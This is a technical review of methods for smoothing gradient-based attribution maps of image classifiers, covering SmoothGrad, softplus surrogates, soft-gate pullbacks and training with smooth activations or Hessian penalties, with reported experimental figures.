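If V is a hundredth of s², the correlation is 0.09 with 10 samples, 0.33 with 50 and 0.96 with 2,500. The ratio of V to s² depends on the network, the image and the noise level. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, which suggests either that the ratio was higher in their network or that viewers do not notice numerical differences of this kind.

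Fixing the random seed makes the attribution map repeatable but no more accurate, since every run then has the same error. It also leaves jumps in the attribution. With a fixed set of N noise draws, the averaged slope for one ReLU unit is a step function of z with N steps, each 1/N high. An adversary who knows the draws could look for inputs where many of these small jumps coincide. Drawing fresh noise for each run prevents this but makes the map vary between runs again.

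More noise tends to require more samples, because more units then switch on and off across the copies. Agarwal and colleagues observed this in small networks that predicted company bankruptcies from 15 features. They compared the map at each test input with the maps at ten neighbours, kept the largest difference, and averaged it over the test set. SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to produce stable maps when the noise variance was 0.01 than when it was 1. At a variance of 1, the differences levelled off near zero after about 200 samples on this dataset and two others. The networks had ten units per hidden layer and used ELU, an activation with no kink in its standard form, so this figure may not apply to a large ReLU classifier.

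### How the noise level limits the change

With unlimited samples, the noise level alone gives a bound on how fast the map can change. If the output of f never exceeds F in absolute value, Wang and colleagues prove that

‖a(y) − a(x)‖ ≤ (2F/σ²) · ‖y − x‖

The bound is proportional to 1/σ², so doubling σ divides it by four. Unlike the Hessian bounds for softplus networks, it can be computed without information about weights or layers, and it also applies to ReLU networks. However, F must be finite over all inputs. F is 1 for class probabilities, but the raw class scores of a ReLU network generally have no upper limit.

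*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) proves a bound that also covers raw scores. If the norm of the network's gradient is at most G, the factor in front of ‖y − x‖ is G/σ, so doubling σ only halves it. Agarwal and colleagues find the same dependence on σ. This rate cannot be improved in general, because the expected slope of the single ReLU unit changes by up to 0.4/σ per unit of z.

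For images, Wang and colleagues' bound is very loose. With class probabilities, pixel values between 0 and 1, and σ = 0.2, it limits the change in the map to 50 times the length of the change in the input. The same assumptions limit the length of the smoothed gradient to 4, so no two maps can be more than 8 apart, and the bound adds nothing for input changes longer than 0.16. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one level on the 0 to 255 scale is a change of length 1.5. Wang and colleagues also give a noise level above which SmoothGrad's bound is lower than the plain gradient's, but this compares only the two upper limits.

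Their attacks are more informative. They searched for perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixel steps that changed the map but not the predicted class. They used 1,000 ImageNet images with a pretrained ResNet-50, and 500 images from each of two smaller datasets. They measured the change by cosine distance, which compares the directions of two maps, and summarized the results across the four perturbation sizes as the area under a curve. They multiplied the gradient and SmoothGrad maps by the input before the comparison.

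In the attack designed to reproduce a chosen map, the area on ImageNet was 0.93 for the plain gradient, 0.76 for Integrated Gradients and 0.47 for SmoothGrad, so SmoothGrad roughly halved the change relative to the plain gradient. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the area only from 0.72 to 0.59. But by rank correlation, which compares the order of the scores, SmoothGrad was less stable than the plain gradient on CIFAR-10 under both attacks.

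Wang and colleagues also tried noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range. By cosine distance, it did slightly better than Gaussian noise on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 it did better under only one of the two attacks. In a separate test, they perturbed 200 ImageNet images to attack the plain gradient, then ran the other methods on the same perturbed images. The maps from Integrated Gradients changed more than those from either kind of noise averaging. An attacker who wants to change a SmoothGrad map therefore has more reason to attack it directly, which takes more computation.

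### Agreement between training runs

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, but averaging over that noise may also make attribution maps more stable when the network changes. Ye and Farnia tested this by training two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of an ImageNet sample, each with 500,000 images, and comparing their maps for the same 512 test images. They used 15 per cent noise and 100 noisy samples per map. They also compared pretrained networks with different training recipes or architectures, including the transformer Swin-T and the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-T.

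They compared maps using SSIM and the overlap of the 500 highest-scoring pixels. The overlap is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in either set, so it is lower than the share of the top 500 that two maps have in common. The table gives their results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

| Networks compared | SSIM, plain | SSIM, SmoothGrad | Overlap, plain | Overlap, SmoothGrad |
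|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, separate training data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50, different recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap between the maps of the two ResNets with separate training data, from about 57 of their top 500 pixels to about 109. About 5 would overlap by chance. Nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed after smoothing, although both networks had learned the same task.

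SmoothGrad did not raise the SSIM between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, and smoothing Integrated Gradients lowered it from 0.268 to 0.242. Both networks use GELU. Their plain gradients agreed more than those of the two ResNets by SSIM, but less by top-pixel overlap. The networks also differ from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the activation.

Ye and Farnia also varied the noise level σ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps fell steadily as σ grew. This is limited evidence of better agreement, because averaging gradients that point in different directions also makes them shorter, which reduces the distance even if the pixels that stand out in each map do not change. Top-pixel overlap does not depend on gradient length, and it was highest at an intermediate noise level.

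Smoothing also moved each map further from the plain gradient of the same network, and the distance grew with σ. Ye and Farnia call this a loss of fidelity. When they trained ten networks, each on a separate part of ImageNet, more noise again made the ten maps vary less but lie further from the plain gradients. They recommend little smoothing for someone investigating why one network made a mistake. A scientist who wants to learn about the data from a trained network can accept more smoothing, because features that persist after retraining are more useful for that purpose.

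Their theory supports the same conclusion but covers less than the experiments. It bounds how much the map can change when one training example is replaced. The introduction gives the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but in the theorem the factor is 1/σ raised to the power 1/(1 + q), where q depends on the step size in training and the curvature of the training loss. Doubling the noise divides the bound by 1.41 when q = 1, but only by 1.07 when q = 9.

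A companion result bounds the loss of fidelity by a constant times σ√d, where d is the number of input values. The proof assumes an activation whose slope changes at a limited rate, so it does not apply to ReLU. Just to the right of its kink, a single ReLU unit has slope 1, but its smoothed slope is close to 0.5 even for very small σ. The ResNets in the experiments use ReLU, so the measured increase in distance is separate evidence and does not confirm the bound.

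### Noise outside the valid range

Gaussian noise has no upper or lower limit, so some noisy pixels become darker than black or brighter than white. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted these in 1,000 ImageNet images, with 50 samples and 20 per cent noise. Every image had some, and they made up 12.62 per cent of the sampled pixel values. Noise pushes a pure black or white value out of range in half of draws, compared with about 1 per cent for mid-grey. The network still produces a gradient for such inputs, although its training data included none like them.

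Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives each input value its own noise level:

σ_i = (distance from x_i to the nearer end of the range) / 2.24

The number 2.24 comes from their recommended confidence level of 95 per cent. At most 2.5 per cent of the draws for any value then fall outside the range. Mid-grey values receive noise of about 22 per cent of the range, and pure black and white values receive none. Because σ_i changes with the image, AdaptGrad's maps are not the gradient of one smoothed function, so Wang and colleagues' bound does not apply to them.

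Zhou and colleagues judged AdaptGrad's maps clearer than SmoothGrad's, even with 10 samples. They also measured sparseness, which is higher when a few pixels have most of the score. On the image network VGG16, sparseness was 0.542 for the plain gradient, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.561 for AdaptGrad. AdaptGrad's maps were also sparser than SmoothGrad's on Inception v3 and ResNet-50, by 0.020 and 0.012. These measurements do not show how much a map changes between nearby inputs or repeated runs, and a sparse map can be as unstable as a grainy one.

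The comparison also does not show why AdaptGrad's maps are sparser. Zhou and colleagues attribute the grain that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to out-of-range samples, but they define this "inherent noise" as the probability of drawing such a sample, so reducing it does not by itself prove that the map has less grain. AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, its average noise level is 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the SmoothGrad maps in the comparison. Testing AdaptGrad against SmoothGrad at 11 per cent would separate the effect of staying in range from the effect of adding less noise.

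## Smoothing a trained network in a single pass

SmoothGrad needs many passes because it uses sampling to estimate how often each unit is on when the input is noisy. For a single ReLU unit, this fraction is Φ(z/σ), so sampling is unnecessary. If a similar formula could replace the slope of every unit in a network, one backward pass would give a smoothed map that is the same on every run.

One way to smooth a trained ReLU network is to copy it, replace every ReLU in the copy with softplus, keep the weights unchanged, and compute one gradient through the copy. Dombrowski and colleagues call this β-smoothing in their 2019 paper. The original network still makes the predictions, and the copy is used only to produce the attribution map.

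### Softplus as an infinite average

The case for β-smoothing rests on a theorem about one unit. Let f(x) = ReLU(w·x), write z for w·x, and add random noise η to z. As with Gaussian noise, the unit's expected slope is the probability that z + η is positive, or in other words that η exceeds −z. Now let η follow the logistic distribution, which has the density

p(η) = β / (exp(βη/2) + exp(−βη/2))²

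For this distribution, the probability that η exceeds −z is s(βz), where s is the logistic function. That is also the slope of softplus with sharpness β:

E[slope of ReLU at z + η] = s(βz) = slope of softplus at z

A single softplus gradient therefore equals the average of infinitely many noisy ReLU gradients, with logistic noise in place of Gaussian noise.

The two kinds of noise are similar. Dombrowski and colleagues match the logistic density to a normal distribution of width

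σ_z = ln(2) · √(2π) / β ≈ 1.74/β

They call this width a variance, but the formula is correct only if the width is a standard deviation. At this width, softplus and the Gaussian average of ReLU have the same output at z = 0, and their slopes differ by at most 0.014.

SmoothGrad adds its noise to the input, where noise of size σ amounts to σ‖w‖ in z, so the matching sharpness is

β = 1.74 / (σ‖w‖)

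In the two-input network 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), the weight vector (2, −1) has norm 2.24, so input noise of σ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 7.8. At (1, 1.99), the softplus gradient with this β is (3.12, −1.56), and SmoothGrad with unlimited samples gives (3.11, −1.55). Both smoothed functions output 0.28 at this point. The softplus gradient has no sampling error.

One step in the proof is approximate. The proof gives every input feature independent logistic noise and assumes that the noise along w has the same distribution. This would be true of Gaussian noise, but a weighted sum of logistic variables is not logistic. With many equally weighted features, the sum is close to normal, and the error in the expected slope is at most about 0.023, which is too small to matter in practice.

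### One β for many units

The argument extends to a network with one hidden layer, provided that each unit gets its own β. If v_k is the weight out of unit k, SmoothGrad with unlimited samples gives

E[∇f(x + ε)] = Σ_k v_k · Φ(z_k / (σ‖w_k‖)) · w_k

All the units receive the same noise, but this doesn't change the average, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. One pass could compute this expression exactly. Softplus would approximate it very closely if unit k had sharpness 1.74/(σ‖w_k‖).

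β-smoothing instead gives every unit the same β, so each unit behaves as if the input carried a different amount of noise. In their robustness tests, Dombrowski and colleagues used β = 0.8. At that value, a first-layer unit with weight norm 1 behaves as if the input noise had a standard deviation of 2.2, and a unit with weight norm 10 as if it were 0.22. Compared with SmoothGrad, β-smoothing blurs units with small weights over a wide region of input space and units with large weights over a narrow one.

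### Why the equality fails in deep networks

In a deep network, the slopes along a path multiply. SmoothGrad averages the product over noisy inputs, whereas β-smoothing smooths each slope separately and then multiplies. The two would agree if the units along a path switched on and off independently, but the same input noise affects all of them.

A chain of n ReLUs shows how large the difference can be. Let each ReLU take the output of the one before, with weight 1 and no constant. Applying ReLU again to its own output changes nothing, so the chain computes max(0, z) at any length, and SmoothGrad's expected slope at z = 0 is always 1/2. After replacement with softplus, the chain computes

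(1/β) · ln(n + exp(βz))

and its slope is

exp(βz) / (n + exp(βz))

At z = 0 this slope equals 1/(n + 1), or 0.09 for ten layers. This value doesn't depend on β, so no choice of β can bring the slope back to 1/2. The smoothed kink has also moved, and the slope now reaches 1/2 at z = ln(n)/β, which is 2.3 for ten layers and β = 1.

Real networks have varied weights and many paths, so some of these errors may cancel. Dombrowski and colleagues state that their theorem covers only one layer. For deeper networks, they observe that the two methods produce similar maps, with much less noise than plain gradient maps.

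*SmoothHess*, a 2023 paper by Torop, Masoomi and colleagues on interactions between features, compared Gaussian smoothing with a softplus copy of the network on a small problem. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce K · x₁ · x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10, depending on the quadrant. They then estimated the mixed second derivative at the origin, where the four quadrants meet. A method that weights all directions equally should return the average of the four values, which is 2.5. Gaussian smoothing stayed close to 2.5 at all but the smallest noise levels. The softplus copy gave 2.5 only in a narrow range of β, somewhere between 100 and about 3,000. Softplus rounds off the kinks inside the network wherever they lie, so the result need not be symmetric around the input. The test measured second derivatives, so it does not show how much the attribution maps differ.

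### Tests on manipulated images

Dombrowski and colleagues tested β-smoothing on images altered to produce misleading maps. They used VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and 100 randomly chosen images for each of six attribution methods. The methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and pattern attribution. LRP passes the class score backwards in shares, and pattern attribution multiplies the weights by learned patterns during the backward pass. Small changes to each image made its map resemble that of an unrelated image. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. The manipulation also worked on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121.

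They then used softplus copies of the network to explain the altered images. As β fell, the maps became less like the attacker's target and more like the maps of the unaltered images. A β of about 1 worked well for all six methods. Raising SmoothGrad's noise level had the same effect. In this test, the attacker had not prepared for smoothing.

In a harder test, the manipulation targeted the smoothed maps themselves. With β = 0.8, the manipulated maps resembled the target less than those of the unsmoothed methods, as measured by mean squared error, SSIM and Pearson correlation. The changes to the images were about as visible as before, or slightly more so. For the plain gradient and LRP, neither β-smoothing nor SmoothGrad was consistently better. β-smoothing needed one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

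SmoothGrad averaged only 10 noisy copies in this comparison. The result therefore shows that one softplus pass can match a rough version of SmoothGrad, but leaves open how it compares with a well-sampled one. For most methods, the searches for manipulated images also ran for 500 steps or fewer against β-smoothing and for 1,500 against the unsmoothed maps, so a longer search against β-smoothing might have narrowed the gap.

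The score also measures only how closely the attacker reproduced a chosen picture, which is narrower than stability. A map can change a great deal without coming to resemble that picture.

In the supplement, the gradient maps became more similar to those of guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution at small β. Guided backpropagation still outlines objects when random weights replace the trained ones. Some of the clarity and stability of β-smoothed maps might therefore come from the image rather than from what the network has learned. Randomizing the weights layer by layer and recomputing the maps would test this.

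### When the copy drifts away from the original

Softplus always lies above ReLU, by

(1/β) · ln(1 + exp(−β|z|))

The difference is largest at z = 0, where it equals ln(2)/β, or 0.69 for β = 1 and 0.87 for β = 0.8. It shrinks as z moves away from zero in either direction, but at β = 1 it is still 0.13 at z = 2.

Since the difference is never negative, every unit in a layer outputs slightly too much. Each sum in the next layer shifts by the weighted sum of these excesses. If positive and negative weights balance, the shifts largely cancel; otherwise they accumulate. In the last convolutional layers of VGG-16, each unit has 4,608 incoming weights. If these average −0.001 and all the incoming units are near their kinks, the sum shifts by about −3.2 at β = 1. A unit with z = 2 in the deployed network would then have z = −1.2 in the copy, and its slope would be 0.23 instead of 1.

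Such shifts can build up from layer to layer until the copy predicts a different class from the deployed network. A map for the deployed network's class would then come from a network that does not predict that class. Even when the predicted class stays the same, the shifts affect the map by changing which units count as on.

In a network without max-pooling, the offset dominates every sum after the first layer when β is very small. All the slopes then approach values that do not depend on the input, so the map becomes the same for every image.

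Centred softplus, which subtracts ln(2)/β from the output, does not solve the problem for a trained network. It matches ReLU at z = 0 but lies ln(2)/β below ReLU for large positive or negative z, so the error moves from units near their kinks to units far from them.

Direct measurements of the drift in predictions are hard to find. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gradient maps of the original network and its softplus copy agree closely at large β, but they did not report how often the two networks predict the same class. A β that suits one architecture may be too small for another. When they used softplus copies to search for manipulated images, they started from β = 10 for VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18. For DenseNet-121 they had to start from β = 30, because at smaller values its softplus map did not resemble its ReLU map.

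DenseNet-121 is deep, and its layers pass their outputs to all later layers in the same block, so the offsets can accumulate along many routes. This is a plausible cause, though the paper does not test it. At β = 10 the largest offset per unit is only 0.07, a tenth of its size at β = 1. If DenseNet-121's map has already changed noticeably at β = 10, the map at the recommended value of about 1 could describe a very different function. A β that works for VGG-16 therefore needs checking before use on another network.

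The check takes little computation because the copy's forward pass already produces a prediction. One can count how often that prediction agrees with the deployed network's on a test set, and repeat the count for several values of β. A low rate of agreement would rule out that β, although agreement alone would not prove that the map is faithful.

### How well the softplus gradient describes the original network

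A β-smoothed map is the gradient of a surrogate network, and the explanation gap that Mehrpanah and colleagues use compares only its graininess with that of the plain gradient. Torop and colleagues test more directly how well each gradient describes the original network, by using it to predict that network's output at random points within a given distance of the input x. Each prediction starts from the original network's actual output at x, so the test measures the quality of the gradient and ignores any offset in the surrogate's output.

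The table gives the mean squared error for the score of the predicted class, in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Largest distance from the input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Softplus gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Both smoothed gradients predicted the network's behaviour around the input far better than the plain gradient, with only a small difference between the two. On two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing items), their errors for class scores also differed by less than 10 per cent. This is good evidence for β-smoothing because the test compares the map with the deployed network, not with the copy.

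The match was weaker for a unit inside the ResNet-18, just before the output layer. The softplus gradient's error for that unit was about four times SmoothGrad's at the smallest distance and about twice SmoothGrad's at the largest.

The good results for β-smoothing also depended on tuning. Torop and colleagues used separate validation images to choose β from more than 100 values. For SmoothGrad they tried only three noise levels, close to the distance divided by √d, where d is the number of features. This rule follows from the length of Gaussian noise, which is about σ√d for noise of size σ in d features. β has no comparable rule, because its effect on the input depends on the weights of every layer. A user who sets β = 1 without tuning may get a worse fit than the one in the table.

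In a second test, for which they also tuned both smoothing methods, they moved each image a fixed distance in the direction that, according to each gradient, should most reduce the probability of its predicted class. Steps based on a gradient that describes the network well should change more predictions. At a distance of 0.4 on CIFAR-10, 34.0 per cent of predictions stayed the same after a step based on the plain gradient, 29.5 per cent after one based on the softplus gradient, and 17.0 per cent after one based on SmoothGrad. Random steps left 98.5 per cent unchanged.

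The softplus gradient is nearly as good as SmoothGrad at predicting the output at random points, which depends on average behaviour around the input. Changing the prediction depends on finding one effective direction, and on that test the softplus gradient achieved less than a third of SmoothGrad's advantage over the plain gradient. Someone who wants to know which pixels would change a decision therefore has reason to prefer SmoothGrad, if they can run the extra passes.

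### Averaging the parts of the gradient

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) try to compute SmoothGrad's average without changing the activation functions or sampling whole networks. They propose their method, SmoothDiff, in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*.

The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and multiplying the Jacobians of all the layers gives the gradient of the network. SmoothDiff uses automatic differentiation, the technique software uses to compute gradients, to decompose the expected Jacobians across the network. It targets only the nonlinear parts that cause shattered gradients. The linear parts need no averaging because their Jacobians are the same at every input.

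Hill and colleagues report a speed-up of more than two orders of magnitude. Any such speed-up depends on how many samples SmoothGrad uses. One pass takes a fiftieth as much compute as SmoothGrad with 50 samples, and a 2,500th as much as SmoothGrad with the 2,500 samples needed to reduce a unit's standard error to 0.01.

Accuracy matters as much as speed, because averages do not generally pass through a product. For two layers with one input and one output each, with slopes J₁ and J₂,

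E[J₂ · J₁] = E[J₂] · E[J₁] + Cov(J₂, J₁)

The covariance is zero only if the two slopes do not tend to rise and fall together. In the chain of ten ReLUs at z = 0, the slopes are either all 1 or all 0, so the average of their product is 1/2, while the product of their averages is 1/1,024. A layer-by-layer method is more accurate the more fully it accounts for these covariances, or the smaller they are in trained networks. Comparing its maps with SmoothGrad's at a very large number of samples would measure the remaining error.

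### Soft gates in the backward pass only

A softplus copy drifts from the deployed network because of its forward pass, but an attribution map needs smooth slopes only in the backward pass. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) therefore leave the deployed network's forward pass unchanged and alter only how the signal travels back. They call this family of methods Semantic Pullbacks.

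At a fixed input, a ReLU network multiplies the input by a matrix that depends on which units are on, then adds a constant vector. The pullback of a class is the set of weights that this matrix assigns to the input features for that class. In a ReLU network, the pullback equals the plain gradient, so it jumps at the same kinks.

To remove the jumps, Satkiewicz and colleagues replace each unit's slope in the backward pass with a soft gate such as

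Φ(z/τ)

where z is the unit's sum in the deployed network and τ, the temperature, sets the width of the transition. They use τ = 0.6 for ReLU. If that is the standard deviation of the normal curve, the gate is about as wide as the slope of softplus with β = 2.9. They also soften max-pooling, a source of jumps that β-smoothing leaves in place. They call the single-pass method SoftPullback, and it takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass.

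The formula equals the expected slope of one ReLU unit under Gaussian noise. For a whole network, Satkiewicz and colleagues assume that each unit's sum is normally distributed around its value at x, independently of the other units. Under that assumption, multiplying the soft gates approximates the average pullback over nearby inputs. Using a single temperature for all units is a further approximation, because input noise changes some units' sums more than others.

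The chain of ten ReLUs shows how much error the independence assumption can introduce. The table compares the slopes for the same amount of smoothing, with β = 1.74/σ and τ = σ.

| Input z | SmoothGrad, unlimited samples | β-smoothing | Soft gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| σ | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 2σ | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 3σ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Near the kink, soft gates differ more from SmoothGrad than β-smoothing does, because each of the ten gates shrinks the signal in turn. Further from the kink, soft gates are closer to SmoothGrad than β-smoothing is, because their forward pass adds no offset. The chain is an extreme case because its units always switch together, but it shows that keeping the deployed forward pass does not make the backward pass equal to SmoothGrad's.

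A map from soft gates is also generally not the gradient of any function. One example is the map for f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + x₂). If its two scores were the partial derivatives of one function, the first score would have to change with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁. With soft gates, the first rate contains the factor Φ(x₁/τ), while the second contains the hard slope of ReLU, 0 or 1, because the forward pass still uses ReLU. The scores are therefore not the gradient of a surrogate network, and the Hessian bounds for softplus networks do not apply. In a ReLU network without max-pooling, the map still changes continuously with the input, since both the sums and the gates do.

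Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their methods on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The table shows results for ResNet-50. They computed Focus on 1,000 separate mosaics of images. It measures how much of an attribution map falls on the images in a mosaic that belong to the target class.

| Method | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
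| Plain gradient | 83.3 | 0.634 | 0.952 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 0.626 | 0.788 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.640 | 0.639 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.746 | 0.119 |
| SoftPullback averaged over noise | 8.1 | 0.713 | 0.220 |

SoftPullback needed roughly one backward pass, and its max-sensitivity was about an eighth of the plain gradient's and less than a fifth of SmoothGrad's. It also scored better than SmoothGrad on two correlation-based measures of faithfulness, 0.389 to 0.331 and 0.420 to 0.364. Averaging SoftPullback over noisy inputs made all five scores worse.

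The improvement in infidelity is harder to interpret. Infidelity penalises a map whose values are too large, even if their pattern is right. A map of zeros would score the average squared change in the output, and a large, erratic gradient can score worse. Part of the fall from 83.3 to 6.0 could therefore come from smaller values. Smaller values alone do not explain the gain in Focus, because multiplying a whole map by a constant does not change how its scores are distributed across the image.

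Max-sensitivity here is estimated from sampled neighbours, so it is weak evidence of robustness to an adversary. β-smoothing has been tested against manipulation aimed at the smoothed maps themselves, and SoftPullback would need the same test before the two could be compared under attack.

Satkiewicz and colleagues also tried following the softened pullback for five small steps and using the total change to the image as the map. On ResNet-50, this lowered infidelity only from 6.0 to 5.4, but it doubled max-sensitivity to 0.244 and took about five times as much computation. The method was more useful for showing what the network associates with a class. For example, ten steps towards "ostrich" added necks, eyes and beaks to photographs that contained no ostrich.

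The experiments compared four gradient methods with their pullback versions on five measures, using ResNet-50, VGG11 and the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT). The pullback version was better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and worse in 7, with the other 7 inconclusive. It was better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the two convolutional networks. On PVT, it was better in 13 of 20 and worse in 5.

Satkiewicz and colleagues left PVT's smooth gates and attention unchanged, so its results do not test softening. The difference there comes from what the pullback omits. For SiLU, for example, the gradient multiplies the signal by s(z) + z · s(z)(1 − s(z)), while the pullback keeps only s(z) and leaves out how the gate changes with the input. The evidence for soft gates therefore comes from the convolutional networks, where one altered backward pass gave steadier maps than SmoothGrad without changing any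 prediction.

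## Training networks with smooth activations

β-smoothing and soft gates start from a finished ReLU network and change something in order to explain it. A developer can instead build the network with softplus before training begins. The smooth network then makes the predictions, and its plain gradient is the exact derivative of the function in use, so the explanation needs no surrogate.

In the two-input example, the softplus output of 0.22 was an error because the ReLU network made the predictions, and its output was 0.03. When the network is trained with softplus and makes predictions with it, 0.22 is the prediction. The offsets that softplus adds in each layer also do less harm, because training fits the later layers to the earlier layers' outputs.

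Training with smooth activations cannot explain a ReLU network that is already deployed, because a softplus network trained on the same images may classify them equally well while relying on different pixels. Mehrpanah and colleagues distinguish methods applied after training, which filter the attribution map, from smooth activations, which restrict the functions the network can learn and somewhat reduce its accuracy.

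### Maps of noisy images

In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues trained 145 versions of a small network on CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers, two max-pooling layers and two fully connected layers. The versions differed in their activation function and in the strength of weight decay and of a penalty on the Hessian.

For each of the 10,000 test images, they computed the plain gradient map of the image and of a noisy copy, then the Pearson correlation between the two maps. Before correlating the maps, they summed the absolute derivatives over the three colour channels, so a derivative that changed sign but not size counted as unchanged. The table gives the average correlation for networks trained with neither weight decay nor the Hessian penalty, with noise levels as fractions of the pixel range.

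| Activation | 0.5% noise | 1% noise | 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

Smoother activations gave more stable maps at every noise level, and test accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the ReLU network's. Mild smoothing (β = 10) closed about 30 per cent of the gap between the ReLU network's correlation and a perfect correlation of 1 at the lowest noise level, but only 3 per cent at the highest. This fits the single-unit analysis, in which softplus helps only when z changes little relative to the width of the smooth band. With β = 1, the band is ten times as wide, and the improvement was large at all three noise levels.

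Each setting was trained only once, and a few runs went visibly wrong. For example, with β = 0.5 and no weight decay, accuracy was 81.9 per cent under the weakest Hessian penalty, but 84.5 per cent with no penalty and 85.5 per cent with one ten times stronger. A difference such as 0.32 against 0.34 could therefore be chance. The rise from 0.32 to 0.61 is much larger and is part of a trend across four values of β.

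Dombrowski and colleagues also found that Laplace noise gave nearly the same results as Gaussian noise, while salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few random pixels black or white, reduced the benefit of softplus. One would expect this reduction, because softplus works best over short distances and even the lowest level of salt-and-pepper noise moves the input much farther than the lowest level of Gaussian noise. That level changed about three pixels, or nine color values. If each value moves by half the pixel range, the step has a length of 1.5 pixel ranges, compared with about 0.28 for the Gaussian noise.

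### Weight decay and the Hessian penalty

The bound on the Hessian also depends on the weights, so smaller weights should make maps more stable even with ReLU. Weight decay shrinks each weight a little at every training step:

w → w − α · (∂loss/∂w + λw)

where α is the step size and λ the strength of the decay. In the ReLU networks, the correlation at 2.5 per cent noise rose from 0.32 without decay to 0.45 at λ = 0.0005 and 0.62 at λ = 0.005. Accuracy rose from 85.8 to 88.6 per cent and then fell back to 86.1. At λ = 0.01 the correlation gained only another 0.02, while accuracy dropped to 81.4 per cent.

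A ReLU network with strong weight decay matched the softplus network with β = 1 and no decay (0.62 against 0.61), even though the ReLU network still had all its kinks. The softplus network did better at the lowest noise level (0.93 against 0.89), where removing kinks should matter most because the input changes are so small.

Another option is to penalise the Hessian directly during training:

total loss = classification loss + ζ · Σ ‖H(x)‖²

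The sum runs over the training images, and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing a full Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this with a random vector v, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. They compute v · ∇f(x) and differentiate it with respect to x, which gives Hv. Products of different entries of v average to zero, so the expected value of ‖Hv‖² is ‖H‖². A single draw gave a relative error of only about 6 per cent in their networks.

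The penalty has no effect on a ReLU network, whose Hessian is already zero at almost every input. The closest available test uses softplus at β = 10, which had little effect on its own at the highest noise level. The table compares the three measures, alone and together, at that level.

| Activation | Weight decay λ | Hessian penalty ζ | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | none | 0.32 | 85.8% |
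| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 0.62 | 86.1% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | none | 0.34 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0 | none | 0.61 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.73 | 85.7% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 85.6% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.73 | 88.2% |

The Hessian penalty improved stability more than any choice of β. At ζ = 10⁻⁵, it raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.84 with almost no change in accuracy. At this strength, β hardly mattered, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.84 for all four values. Softplus was then useful mainly because it gave the network a Hessian that training could reduce.

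The last row is the combination that Dombrowski and colleagues present as their robust network. At ζ = 10⁻⁶, adding weight decay raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points but left the correlation at 0.73, although they conclude that combining the measures works best. A stronger penalty would have been better for stability. With β = 5, λ = 0.0005 and ζ = 10⁻⁵, the correlation was 0.83 and accuracy was 87.8 per cent.

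The same networks can be used to check whether the Hessian is what matters for stability. The network with β = 1 had an average Hessian norm of 59 and a correlation of 0.61. The network with β = 10 and a weak penalty had a norm of 57 and a correlation of 0.60. Stability was therefore nearly the same in two networks with similar curvature, even though their curvature had been reduced in different ways.

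Weight decay does not fit this pattern. At β = 10 and λ = 0.005, the Hessian norm was only 9.5, but the correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.84 for a network with no weight decay and a norm of 8.5. A likely reason is that weight decay shrinks the gradient along with the Hessian. Pearson correlation does not depend on the overall size of a map, so what matters is how much the gradient changes relative to its own length. A small Hessian norm is therefore a poor indicator of a map's stability if the gradient is small too.

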